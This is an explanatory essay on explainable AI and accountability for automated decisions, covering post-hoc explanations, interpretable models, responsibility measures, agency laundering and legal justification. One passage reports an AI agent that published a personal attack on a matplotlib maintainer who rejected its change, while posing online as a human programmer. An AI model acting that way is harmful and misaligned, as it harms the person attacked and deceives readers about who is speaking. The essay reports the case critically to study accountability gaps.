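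Babic and Cohen admit that talk of an algorithm's motives may be "unduly anthropomorphic". They rely on *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) for the claim that people can reasonably resent an algorithm. On that account, a decision-maker is unfair if it cares less about some groups than others, and this shows in the thresholds it applies to them. An example would be a lender that required a higher credit score from women than from men. But somebody at the lender chose those thresholds, or chose a model that would set them, and it makes more sense to resent that person than the software.

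If algorithms have no motives, even an interpretable model cannot reveal any. A points table shows how much a credit score counted, but the motives that matter for blame belong to the people who wrote or adopted the table. The argument shows only that unfaithful explanations can misdirect blame. The patients' group might attack sexism that didn't exist and miss whatever lowered the patient's ranking.

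The warning also applies to newer systems. In a 2025 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Nicholson Price points out that anyone can now ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but that this doesn't mean the reply can be trusted.

### The organisation chooses the explanation

An explanation may also suit the organisation that provides it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where for example a company wants doctors to understand its skin cancer detection software, from adversarial ones, where for example a lender explains a refusal to an applicant. The lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest. People who deal with each other for years have a reason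 to be truthful, because they lose each other's trust if they are caught lying. That reason is weaker when someone asks for an explanation only once.

Bordt and colleagues show how much room an organisation has to choose between explanations of the same decision. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied four explanation methods to the same prediction. SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the person's age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, assigned the largest share to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

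Explanations also depend on which model is chosen. On data about diabetes patients, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of almost equal accuracy. A lender choosing among several good models could take their explanations into account.

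SHAP also compares the applicant with a reference group, which the lender can choose. Suppose a simple model adds 0.002 to the approval score for every point of credit score and 0.01 for every $1,000 of income. SHAP multiplies each weight by the gap between the applicant's figure and the group's average. The applicant has a credit score of 580 and an income of $28,000. If the group is all the lender's customers, with averages of 680 and $58,000, credit score contributes −0.20 and income −0.30. If the group is people from the applicant's town, with averages of 700 and $33,000, credit score contributes −0.24 and income −0.05. The explanation's main reason for the refusal changes from income to credit score, although the model and the applicant are the same.

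Experts could rule out some choices as unreasonable, but Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no agreed truth to check the rest against. There is no single mathematical answer to how much each input contributed to a complicated function's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of shares meets their conditions, but that set depends on how missing inputs are treated, and there are several reasonable ways to treat them. In another experiment, the SHAP explanations of a model that diagnosed breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random diagnoses, so an explanation can look normal even when the model has learned nothing.

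These experiments show that organisations could select convenient explanations, but not that lenders do. A regulator could reduce the opportunity by prescribing one method and one reference group for all lenders, much as accounting rules prescribe how to calculate profit. The prescribed method would be no truer than the others. It would stop lenders from choosing a method after seeing the case, though they could still choose the model.

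Bordt and colleagues would rather have an outside examiner test the model. The examiner must be able to run the model on cases they choose even to check that the explanations match its decisions. With that access, they can test directly whether the model treats women worse than men, so they no longer need the explanations. This argument is convincing for a regulator looking for discrimination, but less so for an applicant with one wrong entry on file, who can't run the lender's model.

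### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin proposes that we stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Her main example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives.

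An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the list of rules that minimises the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to justify its inclusion. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

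The comparison shows that COMPAS gained nothing from its complexity, but COMPAS may be a poor black box, and a better one might outperform the three rules. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods also seem to predict arrests no better than interpretable ones. She notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle to understanding it is secrecy.

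A short list of factors also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If the people entering data get each factor wrong 1% of the time, a COMPAS form with 130 factors has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three factors. A defendant can check three facts and can also object to the rule. A 19-year-old man would see that the prediction was based only on his age and sex, and could argue that these don't justify keeping him in jail.

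But interpretable models do not end the conflict of interest. Bordt and colleagues expected them to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on how they fare when the two sides are opponents. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, have since designed explanations for companies that want to keep such models secret. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. Using their method, the lender might tell a 20-year-old that it refused them because their income was below $5,000 and they were no older than 20. Zhong, Chen and Rudin count this explanation as faithful because it includes the whole rule that applied. The software adds conditions that are true of the applicant, chosen so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible and competitors learn little about the model.

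The applicant learns something true about the income rule but may also think that being a year older will help. By Babic and Cohen's causal standard, age was not a reason for the refusal. Still, an examiner with access to the model could look up the rule and see that it didn't include age, which would have been impossible for a black box with a SHAP explanation because it has no such rule.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

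Babic and Cohen accept that interpretable models can guide people and give the actual reasons, but think they are sometimes less accurate. They cite a mathematical argument by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues that the best interpretable model can't be better than the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all possible models. The argument leaves open whether the difference is large, small or zero. Rudin argues that when many models do about equally well on a task, at least one of them is often interpretable.

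She also thinks the usual comparisons leave out an advantage. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. Being able to understand the results helped the team find false assumptions and correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. A comparison on fixed data would miss this improvement.

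Rudin's claim is mainly about data in tables, and she accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey that takes the opposite side, says that simple models are often relatively inaccurate, particularly on complex tasks. Both can be right, because the data in a table, such as a loan application, is much simpler than an image such as an X-ray.

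Even on tabular data, recent results suggest that interpretable models are sometimes slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks, in which models that combine many decision trees were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but not by much. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network designed to be interpretable. It did better than older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, though on one dataset it did slightly worse than two black boxes built from many trees. A better design could therefore recover some of the accuracy that the older models lost.

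Work from 2026 has widened the choice further. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) belongs to an effort to make large pre-trained models for tabular data interpretable, for instance by tying each prediction to similar past cases, as doctors and lawyers do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The methods designed to produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". A lender could accept the longer training time for a model it will use on thousands of applicants. The general dispute continues, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that one obstacle is the lack of an objective measure of interpretability.

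Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about post-hoc explanations but argues that her remedy is no longer available in many fields, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. Leonelli proposes that the language model read the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, do the reasoning. For a welfare claim, experts would decide in advance how income, residence, employment and contributions bear on eligibility. The language model would extract these facts from the claimant's papers, and the network would calculate the result and send inconsistent facts back to be rechecked. A claimant could then dispute a particular fact or link.

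Nobody has yet shown that this design works at scale, and Leonelli says that translating between the language model's text and the network's variables remains an unsolved problem. A language model that misread a document could put a false fact into the network, with the same effect as the stranger's debt, but the claimant could see it. Leonelli may also overstate how far the choice has disappeared, since a lender can still use a points table where a decision depends on a few facts in a table, as in the loan example.

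### Should the law require them?

Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that under the stricter proposal the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the survey, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions, partly because this would be so hard to prove. A lender that searched for an interpretable model and found none might not have searched well enough.

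Babic and Cohen oppose a general requirement to use interpretable models. They point out that it could reduce accuracy, and that simple rules stop being useful when there are many inputs, since no applicant could plan around a formula with 10,000 of them. They also think a general ban on opaque models would hold back new technology while people are still learning which models work best. They prefer a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which a deployer could overcome with evidence that an opaque model is more suitable.

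Babic and Cohen would accept a less accurate model in return for reliable answers where procedural justice or democratic freedoms are at stake, as in criminal justice or a public health system's allocation of scarce organs. A patient who is refused an organ can reasonably ask whether age, smoking or income counted against them. A less accurate model may give some organs to patients who benefit less from them. Babic and Cohen think fair procedure can be worth that, though they don't say how much accuracy they would give up.

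The stricter proposal would also change who is accountable for a model. Rudin complains that companies profit from black boxes but are not necessarily responsible for individual predictions. A prisoner can serve extra years because of a data-entry error while the developer loses nothing. Under her rule, an organisation that sold or used a black box could be held accountable if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The evidence against the organisation would be a comparison of the two models, and the explanation it had given the prisoner would not matter.

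## The case that explaining a model does not identify who is responsible

Suppose the lender in the loan example used a points table and sent the applicant all of it. The applicant could check every step from the credit score of 580 to the refusal, and the explanation would be exact and sincere. But the applicant wouldn't know who put the stranger's debt on the file, who chose the cutoff, whether the lender knew how often credit files contain mistakes, or whether it had a duty to check them. Critics of explainable AI conclude that even a perfect account of a model can't establish who is responsible for a decision, because responsibility depends on what people chose, what they knew and what they owed to others.

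*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) adds a role that gives someone duties to the usual conditions for blame. In its example, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain caused the wreck and also had the job of keeping the ship safe. Others can fairly demand reasons from anyone who meets all the conditions. An explanation of a credit model describes the software's part in causing a decision.

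### Measuring causal share

Even an exact measure of how much each person contributed to an outcome would not show who was at fault. Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed such a measure, the degree of responsibility, in *Responsibility and Blame*. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If the factor was not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

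If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference. Five other voters would have to switch sides before a single voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any of the winner's six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0.

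In the loan example, the applicant would have been approved if the file had been correct, if the cutoff had been low enough, or if the employee had intervened with the authority to overrule the model. The bureau's entry, the lender's cutoff and the employee's signature therefore all score 1, which doesn't help the applicant choose between them. Or suppose three employees vote on the application and all vote to refuse it. One would have to switch before another's vote became decisive, so each scores 1/2, even if one read the file carefully and another noticed the stranger's debt and said nothing.

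Chockler and Halpern add a second measure, the degree of blame, to account for what people know. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he has a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

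The degree of blame is closer to the everyday idea of blame, but calculating it requires choosing whose beliefs to use. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug can kill people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs. The degree is much higher based on what the doctor should have known from the medical literature and a blood pressure test. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court would have to decide what the doctor's duties were before calculating blame. It would have to do the same for a lender that didn't know its credit files were unreliable.

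The result also depends on which changes count as possible. *Responsibility and Blame* allows for this, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates it with a voter who controls a block of eight votes. A second voter with fewer votes scores 1/2 if the first can split the block four to four, because the second voter could then become decisive, and 0 if the block has to stay together. Similarly, the employee's score depends on whether the lender's policies let employees overrule the model.

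Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions, and what else they could have done, out of their measure of responsibility. They don't present it as a test of fault, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) also describes it as a measure of how critical each cause was. Legal liability can differ from the measure. If two people throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under a common rule of American law, the owner can recover the full $100 from one of them if the other has no money.

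### Blaming the software or the applicant

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that post-hoc explanations can lead people to blame the wrong party, either the software or the person the decision is about.

Lima and colleagues, like Babic and Cohen, treat blame as a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct, a view they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Software that explains its output seems to have reasons, so an applicant who reads "the system refused you because of your postcode" may resent the system and forget the people who decided to use postcodes. Lima and colleagues also suggest that explanations make software seem more capable, and that people put more blame on those they think could have prevented a harm.

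Evidence supports parts of this argument. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Other research found that people blame someone more for acting on a bad reason and less for acting on a good one. People also rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trust explanations too readily. But none of this shows that adding an explanation to a system makes people blame it more. Lima and colleagues infer that it might, and later experiments have tested this directly.

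The argument about decision subjects starts from the idea of meaningful human control, which on one influential account requires someone who understands what a system can do and what effects it may have. Explanations are supposed to give decision subjects that understanding, and counterfactual explanations also tell them what to change. An applicant who learns that a score of 640 would have been enough, and is refused again with 600, may seem to have wasted a fair chance, even though the applicant had no say in the cutoff or the choice of inputs and can't easily raise a score that a stranger's debt is holding down.

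The evidence mainly supports the claim that this control is illusory. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people misused AI explanations even when they had a background in AI. One of those studies was of data scientists, who are in a very different position from loan applicants. They cite no study in which people blamed a decision subject more after reading an explanation, so that step of the argument lacks direct evidence.

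Finally, Lima and colleagues argue that developers could take advantage of both mistakes. A developer that chooses what an explanation includes can emphasise the software's part in a decision, or the applicant's, and leave out its own. Bordt and colleagues' experiments showed how much choice there can be between explanations of the same decision. But Lima and colleagues give no example of a company that chose an explanation for this purpose. They also accept that developers should not always bear sole responsibility, since the deployer or others may share it.

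Lima and colleagues argue that misplaced blame matters even though a court can hold a company liable whatever the public thinks. They say that lawmakers pay attention to public opinion, and that liability rules people find wrong may slow the adoption of useful technology. This gives lawmakers a reason to care who people blame, but it is a weaker point than the claim that companies would escape liability.

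### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility behind a process. In their main example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it alone, but doesn't want to anger the people who teach it. So the chair appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish the subject, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

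Their definition has five conditions, and the chair meets all of them. The chair was morally responsible for the curriculum, gave the committee a causal role in changing it, and implied that the committee was neutral. This obscured the chair's own part, so the chair never gave a proper account of what happened. Software can take the committee's place. But delegation alone isn't laundering. A chair who believed in democratic decisions could appoint an ordinary committee, correctly expect it to abolish the subject, and have nothing to hide.

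Houston's school district used software called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district got rid of 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the method belonged to a private company. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' scores might change. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues object that pupils' progress is a poor measure of how good a teacher is, since most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on test scores. Publishing the formula would have helped teachers find errors, but the district would still have had to say why it dismissed people on the basis of these scores.

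An explanation can be partly true and still launder agency. Uber told its drivers when it expected high demand to push up fares. Drivers who responded put more cars on the road, which made the higher fares less likely. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said of these fares, "The market is setting the price." Demand did affect the price, but Uber had designed the pricing system and encouraged the drivers to come. By contrast, Rubel and colleagues don't count it as laundering when Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings target, because Uber has been open about why it does this.

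Rubel and colleagues also describe a case in which a court avoided laundering without knowing how the software worked. A Wisconsin judge had referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. It ruled that judges could not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The workings of COMPAS were still secret, but the judge clearly had to answer for the sentence. The ruling can't guarantee that judges give their real reasons, though, and Rubel and colleagues admit that this judge may have been influenced by the score and found other reasons afterwards.

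Rubel and colleagues add that companies can use the idea of a responsibility gap to launder their agency. One of Matthias's examples is a toy that learns to move around a house and injures a child. If the manufacturer never tested whether the toy could knock over a toddler, it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist.

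### Operators who take the blame

People may also blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, its operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One pilot then raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the sensor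 problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

The French investigators published a detailed causal explanation that covered the plane's warnings and the pilots' training as well as their mistakes. American news coverage still focused on the pilots, who received most of the blame. Elish describes a similar pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

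The pilots did make a serious mistake, and headlines are only indirect evidence of whom the public blamed. Elish's better evidence comes from formal rules, which can also give operators more responsibility than control. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft, even though the autopilot flies it most of the time. These regulations have stayed the same for decades while automation has taken over more of the flying.

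This is a problem for Baum and colleagues' proposal that Herbert, the human resources manager, should see an explanation before he approves a recommendation. If his employer gives him two minutes for each application and expects him to agree with the system, an explanation won't give him real control, but it will make him easier to blame, because the records will show that it was on his screen.

### Justifying the whole system

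*Beyond Transparency* (Pamuk, 2025) argues that governments need to explain something other than individual decisions or how a model works. A counterfactual explanation places responsibility on the individual by implying that they are the one who has to change. Publishing technical details of the model leaves the public dependent on experts, who often work for the company that built it.

Pamuk lists five things that officials could justify: a decision about one person, the rule behind it, the goal they chose for the system to optimise, how and how well they trained it to meet that goal, and the system's effects on society. Counterfactuals and technical disclosure address the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three and defend them in public, where people can question the officials' values and press for their removal. This resembles Vredenburgh's demand that institutions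 give their reasons for a rule, but Pamuk thinks officials owe the public a justification of the entire system.

The best evidence for this proposal comes from Britain, where the government cancelled the A-level school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to predict students' grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The algorithm didn't use machine learning, but it raised the same questions as systems that do. From a counterfactual explanation, a student would have learned that they needed a higher rank, but the real complaint was that the system favoured private schools.

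The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep average grades close to those of earlier years. People could then connect the results to officials' choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned. Pamuk notes that the algorithm had broken no law. It is hard to tell how much the explanation contributed, because students might have protested anyway once they knew which schools had lost out.

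Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have been unusually open about a tool that scores the risk to children reported to child protection services. They published much of their data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families. Pamuk objects that officials have never publicly defended the compromises they made in designing it, so the debate has stayed among experts.

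Pamuk accepts that justifications work only if the public pays attention and can effectively sanction officials. The proposal is also about governments, and a private lender has no voters to answer to, although a regulator could ask it similar questions. The proposal would do little for the loan applicant, who is complaining about one wrong entry, not the lender's policy.

### When understanding the model is not enough

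The debate has since moved towards obstacles to accountability other than opacity. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reviewed 15 papers, analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals and identified 20 conditions that can prevent accountability. One is opacity, and another is being unable to trace an outcome to a particular decision, source of data or person. The rest include responsibility spread across several companies, employees who are formally responsible but can't intervene, professionals who don't know which standards apply to them, and pressure to make a profit. Nguyen and colleagues argue that solving the technical problems would not make accountability achievable as long as companies benefit from avoiding it.

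They applied their list to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One of these agents proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had presented itself online as a human programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Even a perfect explanation of how the model produced the attack would not have identified that person.

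The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. This fits Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people treat software as an agent when it gives reasons. But it is one person's estimate, and some of those readers may have thought a human wrote the blog.

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case. This is less serious than it seems, because some of the conditions, such as having no legal personhood and being unable to learn from punishment, apply to every current AI system. They also chose an unusually autonomous system, and say that their list still needs testing on more closely regulated ones, including credit scoring, where the loan applicant at least knows the lender's name.

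They describe accountability in such cases as unachievable "regardless of effort", but this applies only while the arrangements stay the same. A company can solve some of the problems by making particular people responsible for particular tasks, and new laws could solve others. They consider accountability impossible under any arrangement only for the AI itself, because it can't experience punishment or remorse. Even then, they say, the law can make people liable even if they weren't at fault.

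### Explanations as part of the evidence

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this and still say that an explanation is part of the evidence about who is responsible. Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25, supports them. In the 1980s this radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Technicians had typed commands that caused it to release radiation while reporting that it had not. Investigators proved that the software was at fault, and the blame went to the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Knowing what the machine had done was essential to working out who was responsible, but people still had to ask who had written and tested the software.

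The same can happen in less dramatic cases. If the mention of the credit score leads the loan applicant to the stranger's debt, the applicant can ask who put it on the file. Pamuk also allows that officials may need technical explanations of a model to justify the system. The critics argue that an explanation has to be combined with evidence about people's duties, knowledge and choices, but none of them shows that explanations are useless for establishing responsibility.

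Explanations may also misdirect blame because of how organisations word them, which organisations could correct. If a lender writes "The system found your credit score too low", the software sounds like the decision-maker. The lender could instead write, "We refuse applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. Your credit score raised our estimate most. Our credit policy team sets this limit and will review your file if you think it contains a mistake." This version uses the same model output, but it identifies who chose the limit and doesn't suggest that the applicant controlled the outcome.

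Lima and colleagues still consider explanations necessary, but want them to avoid presenting the software as an agent, and suggest that the law might require a statement that the software has no intentions. They also want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them, prefer interpretable models, and keep records of who made which decisions. They doubt that companies will do enough of this voluntarily, because a company that benefits from misplaced blame has little reason to correct it. So they want legislation to set out in advance what developers, deployers and decision subjects are each responsible for.

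## The case that an approximate explanation or a justification is enough

Babic and Cohen reject post-hoc explanations because such explanations need not give the real reason for a decision. Some philosophers and lawyers agree that they need not, but think organisations can still give people a worthwhile explanation or justification. One reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it is inaccurate, as a street map is. Another is that people should get a good reason for a decision, even if it isn't what led the model to its output. These replies are distinct because a rough account of how a credit model works may not justify refusing anyone, and a lender may be able to justify a refusal without explaining the model at all.

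### Approximate explanations in medicine

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that methods like LIME and SHAP only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that doctors can still benefit from the approximation. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it most. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

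Hatherley and his co-authors also think explanations give doctors a "functional understanding" of a system, which includes the ability to predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. They cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. A doctor who can make them can better judge how much weight to give the output and tell the patient why. But Buijsman reported experiments in which explanations didn't make people better at predicting what a system would do, so doctors can't count on this benefit.

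*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments and suggests why the results vary. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, and most of the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people could already see. Researchers could find this out in advance by first testing people without explanations. An explanation that passes such a test is useful for the task, but it may still misdescribe the model.

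Hatherley and colleagues also claim that explanations can help doctors justify decisions that rely on AI, but they support this claim with an argument rather than an experiment. They suggest combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", an idea from Theunissen and Browning (2022). From these, doctors would learn how the company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias, and how it worked with the system's intended users. A doctor could then cite the system's record on similar patients as well as the lesion the system highlighted.

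Hatherley and his co-authors admit that in some experiments, people who saw explanations became more inclined to accept the system's output without checking it. They suggest making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before seeing the recommendation. They don't regard explanations as a complete solution, and they also want training for doctors and continued monitoring of systems after hospitals start using them.

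All of this evidence is about people who use a system. A radiologist sees many cases and can check an explanation against the X-ray. The loan applicant has one letter and nothing to compare it with, so the letter's inaccuracies are much harder to spot.

The defence leads to much the same conclusion about the user's moral responsibility as Baum and colleagues' case of Herbert. If the system highlights the edge of an X-ray, where there is no lung, a doctor who still follows its diagnosis has the means to notice the mistake. If the system relied on the edge but highlighted a plausible lesion, the doctor would have an excuse, and whoever supplied the explanation would have to account for the misleading highlight.

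### Simplified models in science

Rudin may be right that every approximation of a black box is wrong somewhere, but scientists use false descriptions all the time, such as physicists' frictionless planes and economists' perfectly rational people. Hatherley and his co-authors quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who argues that because such simplifications help people understand the world, methods for making a black box understandable need not represent it truthfully either.

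Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the same view and draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan's distinction in *SIDEs* (2024) between successful idealisations and deceptive explanations. An idealisation is a distortion that can help people, for instance by making it easier to tell which features matter. Sullivan wants researchers to evaluate which of the two each explanation method produces.

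In the loan example, leaving the length of employment out of the letter would be a reasonable idealisation if it had hardly affected the result, but naming the credit score when the applicant's postcode had determined the result would be deceptive, even if the lender believed it. The comparison with physics is limited because a physicist knows that the calculation ignores friction and can add it back when designing brakes, while the applicant doesn't know what the letter leaves out.

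Simplifying an explanation can also make it less faithful to the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes this as a dilemma. Explanations that follow the model closely may seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while the explanations users find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

Peters thinks developers can keep the connection close enough by testing their explanations. They can hide the features that an explanation highlights and see whether the model's performance falls, or change one feature and see whether the output changes. They can also check whether several explanation methods agree, though this test is weaker because the methods may share a flaw, and Bordt and colleagues found that they often disagree. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof and that current ones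 may still need much improvement.

Peters is replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for an opaque system, meaning they can't vouch for how it reaches its conclusions. Peters objects that developers could then disown their models by insisting that the models are opaque. He thinks developers can answer for a model's conclusions even if they don't know everything that influenced them, because they choose the training data, test the model, remove features and retrain it.

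Peters quotes Koskinen as answering that developers are still morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools they can't vouch for. Koskinen and Peters disagree about what it takes to trust science that uses AI, but neither accepts a model's opacity as an excuse for its developer. The developer's responsibility comes from how it built and tested the model, and would be the same if the applicant had never received an explanation.

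### A legitimate reason for the refusal

In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Hadfield thinks the whole debate has focused on the wrong kind of information. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections and could explain its recommendations, so that doctors could reject them if an important step seemed unjustified. Research on explainable AI still mostly serves developers and expert users. But the legal right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision is about, who usually has little interest in the mathematics and wants to know whether the decision was fair and followed the rules.

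Hadfield imagines scanning a loan officer's brain while the officer refuses an application. The scan might show that activity in a particular region led to the refusal. The applicant would then know a true cause of the refusal but would still have no reason for it, good or bad.

Whether a reason is good depends on the community's rules. Lenders may turn down loans they expect to lose money on, so "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification. Invalid justifications include the applicant's race, gender or neighbourhood, bribes from other applicants, and a random number generator's choice of someone else.

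Babic and Cohen take Hadfield to mean that a bank that refuses a loan can give any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's file, such as a low credit score or a low income, without knowing which of them led to the refusal. But Hadfield adds that people want to know that the decision wasn't random and didn't depend on illegitimate factors. To establish that, a lender has to do more than list acceptable reasons. It has to find out, for example, whether changing an applicant's neighbourhood changes the model's output. So her proposal doesn't require the lender to describe how the model weighed every legitimate factor, but it still requires some evidence about what caused the decision.

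One advantage of justifications is that a loan applicant can check some of them without knowing anything about the model. If the lender says it refused the loan because of an unpaid debt, the applicant can refute that justification by showing that the debt belongs to someone else. If the lender says only that the loan would be unprofitable, the applicant has nothing to check, although Hadfield counts that statement as valid.

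A legitimate reason can also mislead people who try to act on it. Hatherley and colleagues, who mostly defend imperfect explanations, give the example of a manager who rejects an improvement to the company's technology and says there is no money for it. The manager's real worry is how the change would affect their own job. Lack of money would be a good reason to refuse, but anyone who found the money would still be refused. In US credit law, Regulation B avoids this problem by barring lenders from searching the file afterwards for a respectable reason they never considered.

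Hadfield's approach makes it clearer who should answer for a decision. Her valid justification begins "We decided", so the lender commits itself to a standard and claims to have applied it. This wording avoids making software look like the decision-maker, which Lima and colleagues worried that explanations do. Hadfield and her colleagues were also exploring a licensing procedure under which an organisation could use an automated system only if its managers could justify the system's decisions. Managers who had given that assurance could hardly say later that nobody could answer for the results. Whether they deserved blame, or their company owed compensation, would still depend on what they had known and what the law required of them.

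### Do people know their own reasons?

Defenders of approximation and of justification both say that critics apply a double standard, demanding more of software than of people. Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, pointing to the plaques in one region and mentioning her training and excellent record. Her colleagues would normally accept this as a justification, though neither she nor they can rule out other influences on her diagnosis.

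Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

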